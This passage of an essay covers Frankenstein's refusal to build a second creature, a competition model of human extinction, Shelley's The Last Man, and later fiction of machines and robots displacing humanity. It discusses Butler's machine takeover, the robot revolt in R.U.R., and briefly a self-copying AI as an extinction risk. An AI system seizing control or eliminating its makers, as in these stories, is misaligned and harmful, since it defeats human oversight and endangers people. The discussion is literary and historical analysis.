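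Much in Chapter 20 supports this reading. Victor worries that the companion will prefer "the superior beauty of man", which has little to do with human survival. When he returns to clear the laboratory, he almost feels that he has mangled living human flesh. While building the first creature, he looked forward to a new species that would bless him as its creator, with every member owing its life to him. The prospect of a new species horrifies him now that a female could produce its members without his help.

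Mellor's reading explains more than one might expect, but there is another explanation. Before he began the second creature, the first had killed William and framed Justine, which gave Victor reason to fear another creature of either sex. His argument could also be good even if his motive was bad, because his feelings about women don't affect whether the two creatures' descendants could displace humanity.

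### The competition model

Nathaniel Dominy, an anthropologist at Dartmouth College, and Justin Yeakel, an ecologist at the University of California, Merced, tried to calculate whether a second creature could lead to the end of humanity. They published "Frankenstein and the Horrors of Competitive Exclusion" in *BioScience* in October 2016. Competitive exclusion is the principle that two species cannot live on exactly the same limited resources indefinitely, because the better competitor eventually crowds out the other. Simha (2022) traces it to the 1930s, when the biologist Georgii Gause made species of yeast and of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, compete for food.

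Dominy and Yeakel may have been too generous in crediting Shelley with grasping the principle of competitive exclusion a century early. Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply, in an essay aimed partly at Shelley's father, the philosopher William Godwin. Victor also does not mention food when he imagines the future. He pictures a "race of devils" and a life "full of terror", which sounds more like violence than competition.

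Their calculation used the Lotka–Volterra competition equations. The standard form, which appears in *Populations & Ecosystems*, looks like this with humans and creatures as the two species:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = r_H H\left(1 - \frac{H + \alpha_{HC}\,C}{K_H}\right)$$

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r_C C\left(1 - \frac{C + \alpha_{CH}\,H}{K_C}\right)$$

- $H$ and $C$ are the numbers of humans and creatures, and $dH/dt$ and $dC/dt$ are the rates at which those numbers change.
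- $r_H$ and $r_C$ are the growth rates per head when there is plenty of room.
- $K_H$ and $K_C$ are the carrying capacities, meaning the number of each species that the land could support if the other were absent.
- $\alpha_{HC}$ is the burden that one creature places on humans, measured in extra humans. If it is 2, each creature holds back human growth as much as two more people would. $\alpha_{CH}$ is the burden of one human on the creatures, measured in extra creatures.

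Dominy and Yeakel took human population densities from 1816 and inferred the creatures' traits from the novel. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Find That Frankenstein’s Monster Could Have Wiped Out Humanity*, they set the creatures' growth rate at 1.5 times the human rate, partly because the creature healed after being shot. They also assumed that creatures burden humans more than the reverse, as the journalist Nathan Collins reported in *Victor Frankenstein*. None of the press accounts gives the values of $\alpha$, which matter most.

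The accounts mostly agree on the results. Smithsonian magazine reported that humans would go extinct after 4,188 years if the creatures stayed in Europe. Collins gave the year 6006 for the same case, which is 4,188 years after the novel appeared. Both reported a faster extinction if the pair began in South America, and Collins quoted the paper on this. In Dartmouth's *New Horrors in Frankenstein* (2016), Dominy says two creatures could end humanity "in as little as 4,000 years". The Christian Science Monitor instead reported that Europe's established human population could probably have held the creatures off, though it called long-term coexistence questionable. The creatures' competitive advantage varied with circumstances in the model, so 4,188 years may describe only a European case that went badly for humans.

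### A small example

Suppose an island can feed either 1,000 people or 1,000 creatures, and 1,000 people live there when the pair of creatures lands. With plenty of room, the human population would grow by 2% a year and the creature population by 3%, or 1.5 times as fast. Each creature slows human population growth as much as 1.2 extra people would, and each person slows the creatures' growth as much as 0.8 extra creatures would. These numbers are illustrative, except for the ratio of 1.5.

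At first the number of creatures grows by 0.03 × 2 × (1 − (2 + 0.8 × 1,000)/1,000), or about 0.012, a year. That is a growth rate of roughly 0.6% a year, which would double their number in about 117 years. The number of people falls by about 0.05 a year, or one person every twenty years, which is too slow for anyone to notice. The creatures take more than a thousand years to reach 500. By then about half the people are gone, and their number is falling by a little over one a year. The last person dies about 2,750 years after the landing.

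The pair could instead start on a neighbouring island, which could also feed 1,000 creatures but has only 100 people. There, the creatures would double in about 25 years and reach 500 in under 250 years. If they then crossed to the first island in large numbers, they would save most of a thousand years compared with starting there. In Dominy and Yeakel's account, South America plays much the same role as the neighbouring island. In UC Merced's *The Real Horror of ‘Frankenstein’* (2016), Yeakel suggested that the creature's offer to go there may even have been "somewhat treacherous".

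The outcome is very sensitive to $\alpha_{HC}$. On the first island, 1,000 creatures burden the land as much as 1,200 people would, but it can feed only 1,000 people, so the last few humans die out. If each creature were equivalent to 0.9 extra people instead of 1.2, the burden would be only 900 and the humans could recover. The island would settle at about 357 people and 714 creatures. This matches the general condition in LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation* that two species coexist when each can increase from small numbers while the other is at its normal level. The creatures still multiply 1.5 times as fast as people in this version, but their growth rate affects only how soon humanity dies out, not whether it does.

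So the prediction depends on a number for which the novel offers hardly any evidence. The little it does offer counts against the prediction, because the creature says that his food "is not that of man", and creatures who lived on acorns and berries in a forest would compete very little with farmers. Dominy and Yeakel's result requires the creatures' descendants to want what people want, which is possible but is a guess about appetites several thousand years later.

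The equations also leave out a lot. Cadotte pointed out that the two species might kill each other directly, and that farming and cities have changed how many people the land can support. Yeakel replied to the second point by running the model with modern numbers. He started the creatures near Manaus in Brazil, raised the carrying capacity of the Amazon Basin to 10 million people, and found that humans went extinct after about 4,460 years. But he still held the capacity fixed throughout, even though some 150 human generations could have improved their farming or fought back in that time.

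Another assumption, listed in lecture notes from Florida International University, is that individuals of the two species meet at random, but a person in London would not meet a creature in the Amazon. The equations also treat population as a continuous quantity, so two creatures can increase by a hundredth of a creature a year. A real pair can only have whole children, and one fatal accident could end the line. Their children would have had only each other to breed with.

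Dominy and Yeakel wrote in their abstract, reprinted in Dartmouth's *Professor Dominy's new paper*, that Victor's reasoning "has empirical justification". That is too strong, since nobody has observed a species of such creatures. But they did show that a small competitive advantage could let the creatures eliminate humanity without malice or battle, too slowly for any generation to notice. Victor did not think of this, and it makes his fear somewhat more plausible. Dartmouth's press office called the study a thought experiment, which seems right.

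### What the refusal cost

Victor's refusal leads to the deaths of Clerval, Elizabeth, his father (who dies of grief) and Victor himself. He expects more killing, though he does not foresee exactly these deaths. As soon as the creature leaves, he shudders to think who the next victim might be. Later he admits that the threat weighed on him and that he "banished from [his] mind every thought that could lead to a different conclusion".

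Victor makes the comparison properly only in his deathbed speech, where he defends his refusal by saying that more happiness or misery was at stake for his own species than for the creature. The arithmetic supports him. About a billion people were alive in 1816, so even a one-in-250-million chance of killing them all would equal four deaths on average, before counting anyone born later. But almost any imaginable route to extinction is at least that likely, including some that begin with a refusal. The angry creature might have studied the journal, built his own companion, and felt bound by no promise. Victor's choice still looks safer, because finishing the companion would have given the creature a mate at once. His case depends on this difference in likelihood, since the size of the human population does little to support it by itself.

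Victor also describes the bargain unfairly. He says he would be risking the human race for his own peace, but when he agreed to the bargain on the glacier, he was partly trying to protect other people from the creature. They would have shared in the peace, and they suffered after he refused.

Victor made this decision alone on behalf of everybody, but he had even less right to finish the second creature, because people usually need permission to put strangers at risk and don't need it to refrain. No government or scientific society of the time had a procedure for deciding the question. His reasoning supports stopping work, but not tearing the body apart while the creature watched through the window, which he did in what he calls "a sensation of madness". He could have left the body unfinished that night, which would have protected humanity just as well while he thought of a sterile companion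 or asked someone's advice.

### Victor and the precautionary principle

Later arguments for caution about technology often rest on the same reasons as Victor's: something can multiply without further help, nobody can call it back, people not yet born would suffer most of the harm, and those who promise it will behave cannot make it do so. Cadotte's real example was Asian carp, which people have introduced around the world and which now threaten other species. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to put off cost-effective measures against it. The philosopher Hans Jonas set a stricter rule, close to the one Victor arrives at, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity, however good the prize.

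In Victor's case, the danger becomes irreversible very early. Dominy and Yeakel estimate that the creatures would take about four thousand years to drive humans extinct, but people would have lost their easiest chance to prevent it on the day the pair disappeared into the forest. Victor already knew from Switzerland that he could not catch even one creature.

The comparison fails in several ways. A carp has no claim on the people who decide where to release it, but the creature is a thinking being whom Victor had promised a companion, and Victor's caution condemns the creature to a life alone. A government that refuses a new pesticide also loses only some crops, whereas Victor refuses under threat from the creature, who then murders people close to him. But giving in would have taught the creature that threats work, and he could have come back with another demand.

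The largest difference with AI is how the danger multiplies. One creature cannot reproduce alone, so Victor could still prevent a new species after making the first. Software needs no mate to reproduce, so anyone who worries about an AI system that could copy itself, as some writers on AI risk do, would have to apply Victor's argument to the first such system.

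## The Last Man and the plot of human extinction

Victor Frankenstein destroys the second creature because he fears for the human species. In *The Last Man*, which Shelley published eight years after *Frankenstein*, the species does die out, from a plague that nobody made. The novel has no maker to blame and no rebellion to put down, so critics disagree about whether the disaster is anyone's fault.

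### How humanity dies out

The plague appears only about halfway through the novel, during a war in which the Greeks besiege Constantinople. Their soldiers refuse to enter the city when they hear that plague is killing people inside. The disease then appears in Athens and spreads along the routes of armies, merchants and travellers. English exporters and bankers go bankrupt well before anyone in England falls ill.

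The plague kills the English as readily as everyone else, although they think they are safe. They have the sea around them, and Verney recalls a comforting theory that the plague belongs to hot countries, would die in a northern climate, and "never feasts on the pale-faced Celt".

Ryland, the leader of the popular party, has just become Lord Protector on a promise to abolish the nobility. When the plague arrives, he abandons his office and flees north, where he later dies alone among the provisions he has hoarded. Adrian, the former king's son, takes over. He is frail and has never wanted power, but he governs well. He keeps order, finds help for the sick and the poor, and restricts trade and travel, though people still die in huge numbers every summer. When survivors from America plunder their way through Ireland and Scotland into England, he raises an army and then talks both sides out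 of fighting.

Verney is the only character in the novel known to catch the plague and recover. He falls ill after a dying man clutches him in a dark room and he inhales the man's breath. Some critics think Shelley had inoculation in mind, but she does not explain his recovery.

Two minor characters show people looking for comfort in the wrong places. The astronomer Merrival hardly notices the plague because he is busy predicting that the earth will be a paradise in a hundred thousand years, and his family dies while he calculates. In Paris, a false prophet tells his followers that faith in him will protect them, and hides the bodies of those who fall ill. A young mother, Juliet, discovers the fraud and is killed as she exposes it. The prophet then kills himself.

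The plague dies out in the Alps after seven years, while four people are still alive. Typhus and a storm then kill three of them. This makes the plot more plausible, because the disease only has to leave so few people that ordinary bad luck can kill them.

### Bad government or indifferent nature

Eileen Hunt, who reads *Frankenstein* as the story of a deserted child, thinks political failure causes the disaster in *The Last Man*. In a 2022 article for the *Review of International Studies*, she compares the novel with the Greek historian Thucydides's account of the plague of Athens. In 430 BCE, the general Pericles ordered the population behind the city walls to escape the Spartans, which shut them in with a disease that had come through the port. Shelley mentions the plague reaching Athens, and Hunt believes Shelley learned from Thucydides that a bad decision in wartime can turn an illness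 into a catastrophe. In the novel, the leaders of France and England fail to stop trade, travel and military campaigns in time.

Hunt also treats the plague as a metaphor. She points out that Verney writes the word in capitals when he first recalls the outbreak, and that Shelley never settles how the disease spreads. Shelley knew real infections well, since three children she had borne or cared for had died of dysentery, malaria and typhus. Hunt concludes that "PLAGUE" stands for many kinds of destruction that people bring on themselves, including war, corruption and despair.

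These two arguments do not fit together well. A government could have slowed the plague by closing the ports if it is a disease that ships and soldiers carry, but closing them is irrelevant if the plague is a symbol of human failings. Verney also reports that the plague was not contagious in the way scarlet fever is, and that the air might be infected, in which case even a prompt quarantine might have failed.

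Adrian is a more serious difficulty for Hunt. Shelley replaces England's cowardly ruler with the capable Adrian, who spares people a lot of panic and violence but does not save them. Hunt could reply that Adrian takes over too late, after war and trade have carried the disease across the world. But Shelley gives little reason to think that a world full of people like Adrian would have survived.

Other critics give nature more of the blame. *The ultimate off-season*, a 1988 Christian Science Monitor review of a reprint, stresses that an indifferent nature gives Verney no comfort at the end, and that only art and the remains of civilisation do. *Mary Shelley's Malthusian Objections* (Cameron, 2012) finds that Shelley agreed with Thomas Malthus on many points, including that people suffer under every form of government. If so, replacing Ryland with Adrian could never have been enough. Shelley's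 father, William Godwin, was more hopeful. According to Marino on The Keats-Shelley Blog, he believed that the human mind, once free of bad institutions, might eliminate disease and even death. Adrian similarly predicts, after the Greeks defeat the Turks, that poverty will disappear and sickness with it, but the plague spreads soon afterwards.

The literary scholar Paul (2024) argues that readers see *The Last Man* as gloomier than it is, because the plague leads to cooperation and political engagement instead of chaos. He is partly right, especially about Adrian's England, where rank stops mattering and people share work. But the novel also has an invasion from Ireland and a sect in Paris, and Hunt thinks England eventually slides into something like the war of all against all that Thomas Hobbes expected wherever government collapses. Shelley seems to have thought that people could behave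 well in a catastrophe for a surprisingly long time, though not indefinitely.

Politics in the novel determines how quickly people die and how cruelly they treat one another beforehand, but the disease kills nearly all of them. Hunt is right that Shelley cared about these effects of politics, which fill most of the book, but Hunt relies too much on politics to explain why nearly everyone dies.

### Earlier last men

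Percy Shelley is supposed to have stood beside Lake Geneva with Byron in 1816 and wondered what would happen if the sun went out. He supposedly said that humanity would die until only one man was left, and "suppose one of us!" The literary scholar Catherine Redford (2014) repeats the story but warns that Cyrus Redding, the journalist who circulated it, heard it from an unnamed friend and did not print it until 1847. Several writers of the time were certainly interested in the same idea, though.

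The French writer Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville wrote about the last man before Shelley did, in *Le Dernier Homme* (1805), which appeared in English the following year. In his novel, people lose the ability to have children, until only one fertile man, Omegarus, and one fertile woman remain. They plan to repopulate the earth, but Omegarus has a vision of the degenerate race that would descend from them, decides that God means humanity to end, and leaves her. Like Victor in Orkney, he refuses to let a couple reproduce because of what he imagines their descendants will be like, but Grainville has God approve of the refusal.

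Byron's "Darkness", written in the summer of 1816, removed God's plan and the couple's choice. The sun goes out, and people burn their houses for light, fight, starve and eat one another. The last two inhabitants of a great city meet beside a dying fire, see each other's faces, and die of horror. No one in the poem learns why any of it happened. Rumours that the world was about to end had spread through Europe that year, and the skies were unusually dark, but reviewers found the poem baffling.

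The Scottish poet Thomas Campbell brought God back into the story with his short poem "The Last Man" (1823), whose hero watches the sun die without distress because he is certain of going to heaven. Few critics noticed the poem until it was reprinted in 1825, when its resemblance to Byron's "Darkness" led them to accuse Campbell of plagiarism. He answered that Byron had taken the idea from him in a conversation some fifteen years earlier.

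Grainville, Byron and Campbell had destroyed the world along with its inhabitants, but Shelley killed only the people. The sun keeps rising, and Verney can walk into any house in Rome and find food in the larder. Shelley also spends hundreds of pages on her characters' marriages and elections before the plague begins, so the reader knows what is being lost. The characters never learn what purpose, if any, the plague had.

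### Extinction and apocalypse

In the religious sense, an apocalypse is an end of the world that reveals a meaning or a judgement, as in Campbell's poem. Extinction need not reveal anything, and nobody would be left to understand a revelation.

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, argued on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas* that the idea of human extinction first appeared in the eighteenth century, much later than the idea of apocalypse. People before then could picture everyone dying, but in his view they could not see this as a permanent loss, because they assumed that humanity, or something just as good, would eventually come back.

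He traces the assumption to what the philosopher Arthur Lovejoy called the principle of plenitude, which holds that every genuine possibility is realised sooner or later. Minds like ours are evidently possible, and they would still be possible if they disappeared, so on this principle the universe would in time produce them again.

People held on to the principle despite evidence against it. In the late seventeenth century, the English scientist Robert Hooke proposed that earthquakes had wiped out whole species, and the astronomer Edmond Halley suggested that a comet could destroy all life on earth, but both expected new inhabitants after each disaster. Hooke even imagined a learned civilisation before the present one. Around 1750, the French surgeon Claude-Nicolas Le Cat described a similar cycle of ruin and renewal, but left it unclear whether people would return after the next ruin. When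 a shocked reviewer demanded an answer, Le Cat replied that there were already enough buried men and animals to interest the inhabitants of the new world, "if there be any". In the 1830s, when nobody could seriously deny that species had died out, the geologist Charles Lyell still thought the iguanodon might one day return to the woods.

In Moynihan's view, scientific evidence alone was therefore not enough to make people worry about human extinction. They also had to separate facts from values. As long as they believed that the universe was by nature as full of moral worth as it could be, they could assume that whatever ought to exist would exist. Enlightenment philosophers, above all Immanuel Kant, came to see moral rules as something that thinking beings impose on themselves. On this view, nothing in nature would uphold justice if nobody were left to care about it. Extinction could then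 end everything that matters, which gave people a reason to try to prevent it.

This argument explains why someone might have studied fossils for years without worrying about humanity, but it is less convincing about when the worry became possible. Lyell admitted only in the late 1850s, in private notebooks, that extinction must apply to humans as well as animals, some thirty years after Shelley published *The Last Man*. She may have been ahead of the leading geologist of her time, or imagining extinction may require less philosophy than Moynihan thinks. Verney grieves for his friends, his children and the people who used to fill the streets. Knowing that intelligent beings would evolve again in fifty million years would hardly console him, so even a firm believer in plenitude had reason to dread human extinction.

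Shelley also doesn't fit neatly on Moynihan's side. In Hunt's reading of the ending, Verney comes to think that humaneness need not die out even if human beings do. Moynihan would presumably answer that humaneness can't exist without someone to be humane. Hunt prefers the original Greek meaning of apocalypse, an uncovering, and argues that in this sense an apocalypse is always a beginning. That can't be true of an extinction unless some other species benefits, though it may be true of a disaster with survivors.

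The philosopher Émile Torres, a former contributor to research on existential risk who has become one of its sharpest critics, gives a longer history in *Human Extinction* (2023). Torres divides the Western past into five periods by how people felt about the prospect:

- Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most people thought humanity was indestructible, largely because Christianity left no room for its final disappearance.
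- From the 1850s, physicists' discovery that usable energy runs down made extinction look certain but very distant.
- After 1945, nuclear weapons meant that people might do it themselves, and soon.
- From the 1980s, evidence that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs suggested that nature might do it at any time.
- Around the turn of the century, new technologies persuaded some researchers that the worst dangers were still to come.

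Torres dates the decisive change later than Moynihan does and attributes more of it to the decline of religion. The two histories differ less than they seem to, since Lyell's change of mind also came in the 1850s. In both, *The Last Man* is an early exception. This is perhaps to be expected, since Shelley was a novelist and only had to make extinction vivid, not persuade anyone that it would happen.

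Critics of Moynihan have also objected that he leaves out eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. From the 1880s, its supporters were among the most eager writers on the long-term future of the species, and governments used their ideas to justify forced sterilisation. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" for the project of improving human nature, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. The omission barely affects Moynihan's dating, because his turning points are earlier, but it makes his story too flattering. He describes people learning to take responsibility for humanity's future, and some of those people decided for themselves which human beings that future should contain. The same idea appears earlier in Grainville, whose hero would rather have no descendants than have degenerate ones.

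### The problem of the survivor

The narrator of humanity's end has to outlive everyone else long enough to write the story down. Verney notices the absurdity and asks who will read his book. He then dedicates it to "the illustrious dead" and commands their shadows to rise and read about their fall. *Siren Song to the Last Man* (2022) discusses this passage as an address to no one.

Shelley has the Sibyl foresee the book, so that a traveller can find it in 1818. Byron and Campbell present their poems as dreams, and Grainville's narrator sees the future with the help of a spirit. All four writers needed a way to tell the story before it happened, because no one would be left to read it afterwards.

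Because these stories need a witness, people have to die slowly enough for somebody to watch, and at least one person has to be immune, lucky or far away. The reader follows that person, although in a real extinction the reader would almost certainly be among the early dead. If Percy Shelley did make the remark at the lake, he too imagined the whole human race dying except himself or Byron. Even in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), where robots exterminate humanity, one man survives to talk about it.

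A catastrophe that killed everyone in an afternoon would make a poor novel, and so would one in which the last few thousand people died in scattered villages without knowing about each other, but neither is less likely for that reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "good-story bias" for the tendency to judge a scenario's likelihood by how well it works as a story. The risk of extinction is also hard to estimate from history. People can use records of past floods and epidemics to estimate how often they happen, but no one could ever consult a record of human extinction, so the fact that it has never happened is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

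A survivor also gives the author a reason for hope. Verney sails off thinking that a pair of lovers may have escaped somewhere, and Hunt connects this ending with later novels by Margaret Atwood, Octavia Butler and Emily St. John Mandel. In Mandel's *Station Eleven* (2014), a flu kills most of humanity, but the heroine sets out at the end to find the source of some electric lights near Lake Michigan. These later writers have moved from extinction to recovery. Hunt welcomes this as a more useful kind of story, and it may well be. But for anyone concerned with existential risk, a catastrophe that leaves a few survivors who rebuild is enormously different from one that leaves none, and a hopeful ending can make that difference look small.

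### A theme more successful than its novel

*The Last Man* came out in 1826, after the quarrel between Campbell and Byron's admirers had made its subject a joke. The *Monthly Magazine* observed that the word "last" was evidently not final enough to stop people from adding to it. Redford lists other works on the theme from the same year: two anonymous poems, a short story in *Blackwood's*, a musical setting of Campbell's verses, and a satire by Thomas Hood. In Hood's satire, a hangman hangs the only other man left on earth, a beggar, then regrets it and finds that no one is left to hang him.

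Reviewers were already tired of the last-man theme when Shelley's three-volume novel appeared. The *Monthly Review* blamed "a diseased imagination", and the *Literary Gazette* complained of a "sickening repetition of horrors". The University of Sydney's *Mary Shelley's The Last Man is a prophecy of life* (2020) attributes the novel's failure partly to its timing, after two decades of similar works. It connects the popularity of the theme with a new understanding that species could go extinct, at a time when people were first recognising dinosaurs. Shelley later counted the novel among her favourites. After a pirated American edition in 1833, no publisher reprinted it until 1965.

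For 132 years, anyone who wanted to read *The Last Man* had to find an old copy. Claims about its influence therefore need care, since a writer in 1900 could have found the ideas of a plague and a lone survivor elsewhere. Hunt nevertheless traces a long line of later works back to it. She calls M. P. Shiel's *The Purple Cloud* (1901) its closest adaptation. In that novel, a poisonous gas kills nearly everyone, and the last man wanders the earth until he finds a woman in the ruins of Constantinople. The setting may be a link to Shelley, whose plague breaks out during the war there. But Hunt relies mainly on such resemblances and cites no letter or diary in which Shiel mentions the book.

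The later links are firmer. Hunt identifies Shiel as the nearest source for Richard Matheson's *I Am Legend* (1954), in which a plague turns everyone except one man into vampires, and he eventually realises that he is the monster to the new majority. The 1964 film of the novel, *The Last Man on Earth*, helped inspire George Romero's *Night of the Living Dead* (1968) and, through it, the modern zombie film. Millions of people therefore know Shelley's plot without having heard of her novel. If the first link is weak, however, the plot they know may come as much from Byron or Campbell as from her.

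At the end of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, the delirious narrator sings about the last man left alive, in words that come from Hood's satire. The song is evidence that Wells had read Hood. He certainly knew *Frankenstein*, because he mentioned it in a manuscript, but Hunt says only that he may also have come across Shelley's *The Last Man*.

George Orwell's debt to Shelley is easier to argue for, although it is probably to her journal rather than her novel. His working title for *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was "The Last Man in Europe". In 1944 he reviewed an anthology of diaries that included her entry of 14 May 1824, where she calls herself the last man and says her companions are "extinct before me". In the novel, which he wrote a few years after reading that passage, the torturer O'Brien tells Winston Smith that he is the last man and that "Your kind is extinct". Hunt admits that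 nobody knows whether Orwell read Shelley's *The Last Man*. There is also a rival explanation for the working title. Alfred Noyes had published a popular novel called *The Last Man* in 1940, which may be why Orwell dropped his title.

Noyes's novel changes the plot by making humans the cause of extinction. Shiel's gas had come from a volcano, and Shelley's plague had no particular origin. Noyes's narrator compares his experience with nineteenth-century stories of the last man, but the cause of death is now a secret weapon that stops the human heart, which both sides in a world war use as a last resort. Once writers began to give the extinction plot a human inventor, they only had to give the weapon a mind of its own to combine that plot with the plot of *Frankenstein*.

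### An extinction scenario for futurists

Researchers who study the future came to the novel late. *A literary human extinction scenario* (Tonn and Tonn, 2009), published in the journal *Futures*, summarises it, assesses how it relates to contemporary research on the future, and uses it to introduce the history of apocalyptic writing. In this field, a scenario is a written account of events that could lead to some outcome. Researchers usually write one to help people think through a danger, not to predict what will happen. *The Last Man* suits this purpose fairly well because Shelley follows the consequences of the plague through trade, government, migration and religion instead of skipping to a depopulated world.

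For comparison, *A singular chain of events* (Tonn and MacGregor, 2009), in the same issue, describes a modern scenario of how humanity might disappear. First, several disasters sharply reduce the population within a few years. Civilisation and technology then decline, and more people die. Finally, the survivors are no longer equipped to deal with global environmental changes, and the last human suffocates by the year 3000.

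Shelley's plot is similar. The plague kills almost everyone, the survivors abandon their country and most of what made it work, and a storm drowns people sailing a small boat by themselves. In her version this takes less than ten years instead of nearly a thousand, and she leaves Verney alive to describe it, whereas Tonn and MacGregor didn't need a narrator. The resemblance doesn't prove that they borrowed from her, because anyone who tries to work out how a whole species could die is likely to notice that a single disaster will probably leave some survivors.

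## Later stories in which created beings destroy humanity

Victor Frankenstein feared the pair of creatures because they could have children. Later writers gave created beings faster ways to threaten everyone, such as mass production, control of the world's economy, and nuclear missiles. The historian W. Warren Wagar found a similar shift in other stories about the end of the world. In his survey *Terminal Visions* (1982), most of the endings had natural causes before the First World War and human causes afterwards.

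### Butler's patient machines

The English writer Samuel Butler described a takeover by machines in 1863, when he was farming sheep in New Zealand. He did so in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, signed Cellarius and printed as *Darwin Among the Machines* (The Press, 1863). Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler argued that machines were evolving too. He reasoned that people keep and improve the most useful machines and abandon the rest, which does for machines what natural selection does for animals. The pocket watch, for example, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Butler thought that machines would eventually surpass their makers, who would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

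In Butler's version, people lose control to machines without any revolt, as more of them each year spend their working lives looking after machines. He expects the machines to be kind masters, because they will need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. At the end of the letter, he calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, people are slaves already. The argument is clever but a little unfair, because people also depend on wheat without being enslaved by it.

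Butler reworked the letter as "The Book of the Machines" in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The people of Erewhon once read an argument like his, believed it, and got rid of all the machinery invented in the previous 271 years. Butler was joking at least some of the time, though it is hard to tell when. His plot comes from Darwin and owes nothing obvious to Shelley. It has no single maker or neglected creature, and humanity survives in comfort.

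### The robots of *R.U.R.*

The Czech writer Karel Čapek combined the story of creators losing control of their creation with the story of human extinction in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play from 1920 that appeared in English in 1923. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. A factory makes Čapek's robots from an artificial living substance rather than metal. Old Rossum, who discovered the substance, wanted to prove that God was unnecessary, and spent ten years making a man who lived for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, didn't share that aim. He left out everything that a worker doesn't need, such as the wish to play the piano, and began selling the robots.

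Robots soon do most of the world's work. Governments buy them as soldiers, and human beings stop having children. A scientist at the factory, Dr Gall, explains that people have become superfluous. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse and the governments want bigger armies. Gall says nobody has the courage to demand a complete stop to production, because robots are so convenient. Humanity is already dying out before any robot rebels, and would presumably have disappeared within a lifetime even if the robots had stayed obedient.

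When the robots do rebel, they order one another to kill all mankind. The factory's managers, trapped in a drawing room, argue about whose fault it is. Gall confesses that he secretly altered a few hundred robots to make them more irritable and more human. Helena, the general manager's wife, says she asked him to, hoping that more human robots would hate people less. Busman, who keeps the accounts, replies that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones. He blames the number of robots, which the company made to meet demand. Alquist, the builder, blames everyone's greed. The robots' leader, Radius, has already given Helena a simpler reason by telling her that he wants to be master over people.

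Readers of *Frankenstein* have a similar argument about whether to blame the maker, the creature or the people who mistreated him. Čapek adds a market, in which no single person decides how many robots to make. The anthropologist Morton Klass argues in *The Artificial Alien* (1983) that Shelley was concerned with one man who does something forbidden and endangers his soul, while Čapek asked whether a whole society could do so. Busman's arithmetic is not quite decisive, though, because Radius is one of the altered robots, and a few hundred leaders might be enough to start a revolt among millions.

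Čapek's robots spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do. When he asks why they killed everyone else, the robot Radius answers, "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings." Sparing only Alquist is a mistake, because Helena has burned the instructions for making robots and Alquist, a builder, can't reconstruct them. Eight million robots die in the first year, and the rest will wear out within twenty. Butler had warned that machines would be as badly off as people, or worse, if humanity disappeared before machines could reproduce by themselves, and the robots learn this too late.

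At the end of Čapek's play, two robots, Primus and another Helena, fall in love, and Alquist sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve. Čapek treats this as a happy ending, though it is almost exactly what Victor tore up his second creature to prevent.

*R.U.R.* resembles both of Shelley's plots, with a scientist who imitates God and a last man who outlives his species. But Čapek himself pointed to a different source, later describing his robots as a mass-produced version of the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend.

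### What Asimov objected to

By the 1930s, robots that turned on people were a cliché of American science fiction magazines. Isaac Asimov, who began reading the magazines as a boy, grew tired of such stories. In the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), quoted on a University of Michigan website, he blamed the influence of "Frankenstein and Rossum" for the recurring plot in which "robots were created and destroyed their creator". He evidently saw Shelley's and Čapek's stories as a single template.

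Isaac Asimov found this plot dull and thought it was wrong about engineering. In a passage reproduced by Aberystwyth University, he wrote that knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, and that a robot's designers would likewise try to make it safe. He accepted that knowledge was dangerous, but thought people should respond by using more knowledge to control the danger, not by giving up. He called the opposite attitude the Frankenstein complex, which he defined as "the unreasoning human fear of robots".

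Asimov presented himself as the man who broke the pattern, a claim The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls "a trifle disingenuous". Others had written about likeable robots before him, including Eando Binder, a pen name shared by the brothers Earl and Otto Binder. According to the encyclopedia's entry *Binder, Eando*, Otto alone wrote the stories about the robot Adam Link, beginning with "I, Robot" in January 1939. Asimov acknowledged this story as an inspiration (Harris 2018), and his own later collection had the same title.

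A kindly scientist, Dr Charles Link, builds the robot Adam Link and trains him carefully. As Nicoll (2017) recounts in *Like a Mirror Held Before Me*, Dr Link dies in a household accident and people immediately accuse Adam of killing him. Robohub's *The original I, Robot had a Frankenstein complex* (2022) adds that the police kill Adam's dog, and that Binder explicitly compares people's treatment of Adam with their treatment of Shelley's creature. Adam finds a copy of *Frankenstein* in the house and learns from it why everyone is afraid of him. He rejects what he takes to be its premise, that an artificial man must turn against humanity. This premise is closer to the 1931 film than to the novel.

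Binder kept the hostile crowd from Shelley's plot but replaced the creator who runs away with one who stays. Adam remains gentle, as readers who blame the creature's violence on Victor's desertion would expect. Because Binder chose this outcome, the story is not evidence that they are right.

The phrase "Frankenstein complex" first appeared in Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot", which *Astounding Science Fiction* published in March 1947. Peter Bogert, a mathematician at a robot company, uses it to tease his colleague Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist who wants to destroy 63 robots because one of them may be dangerous. Bogert concedes that her fear "has a certain justification", since otherwise nobody would have needed to build safety rules into robots. Asimov later used the phrase for an irrational fear, but in this story Calvin's fear proves correct when the robot tries to attack her.

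### How the Three Laws go wrong

Asimov's safety rules are the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in "Runaround" (1942) and which appear throughout *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950):

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

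The Laws mostly rule out rebellion, so Asimov needed something else to go wrong. He usually found it in the rules themselves.

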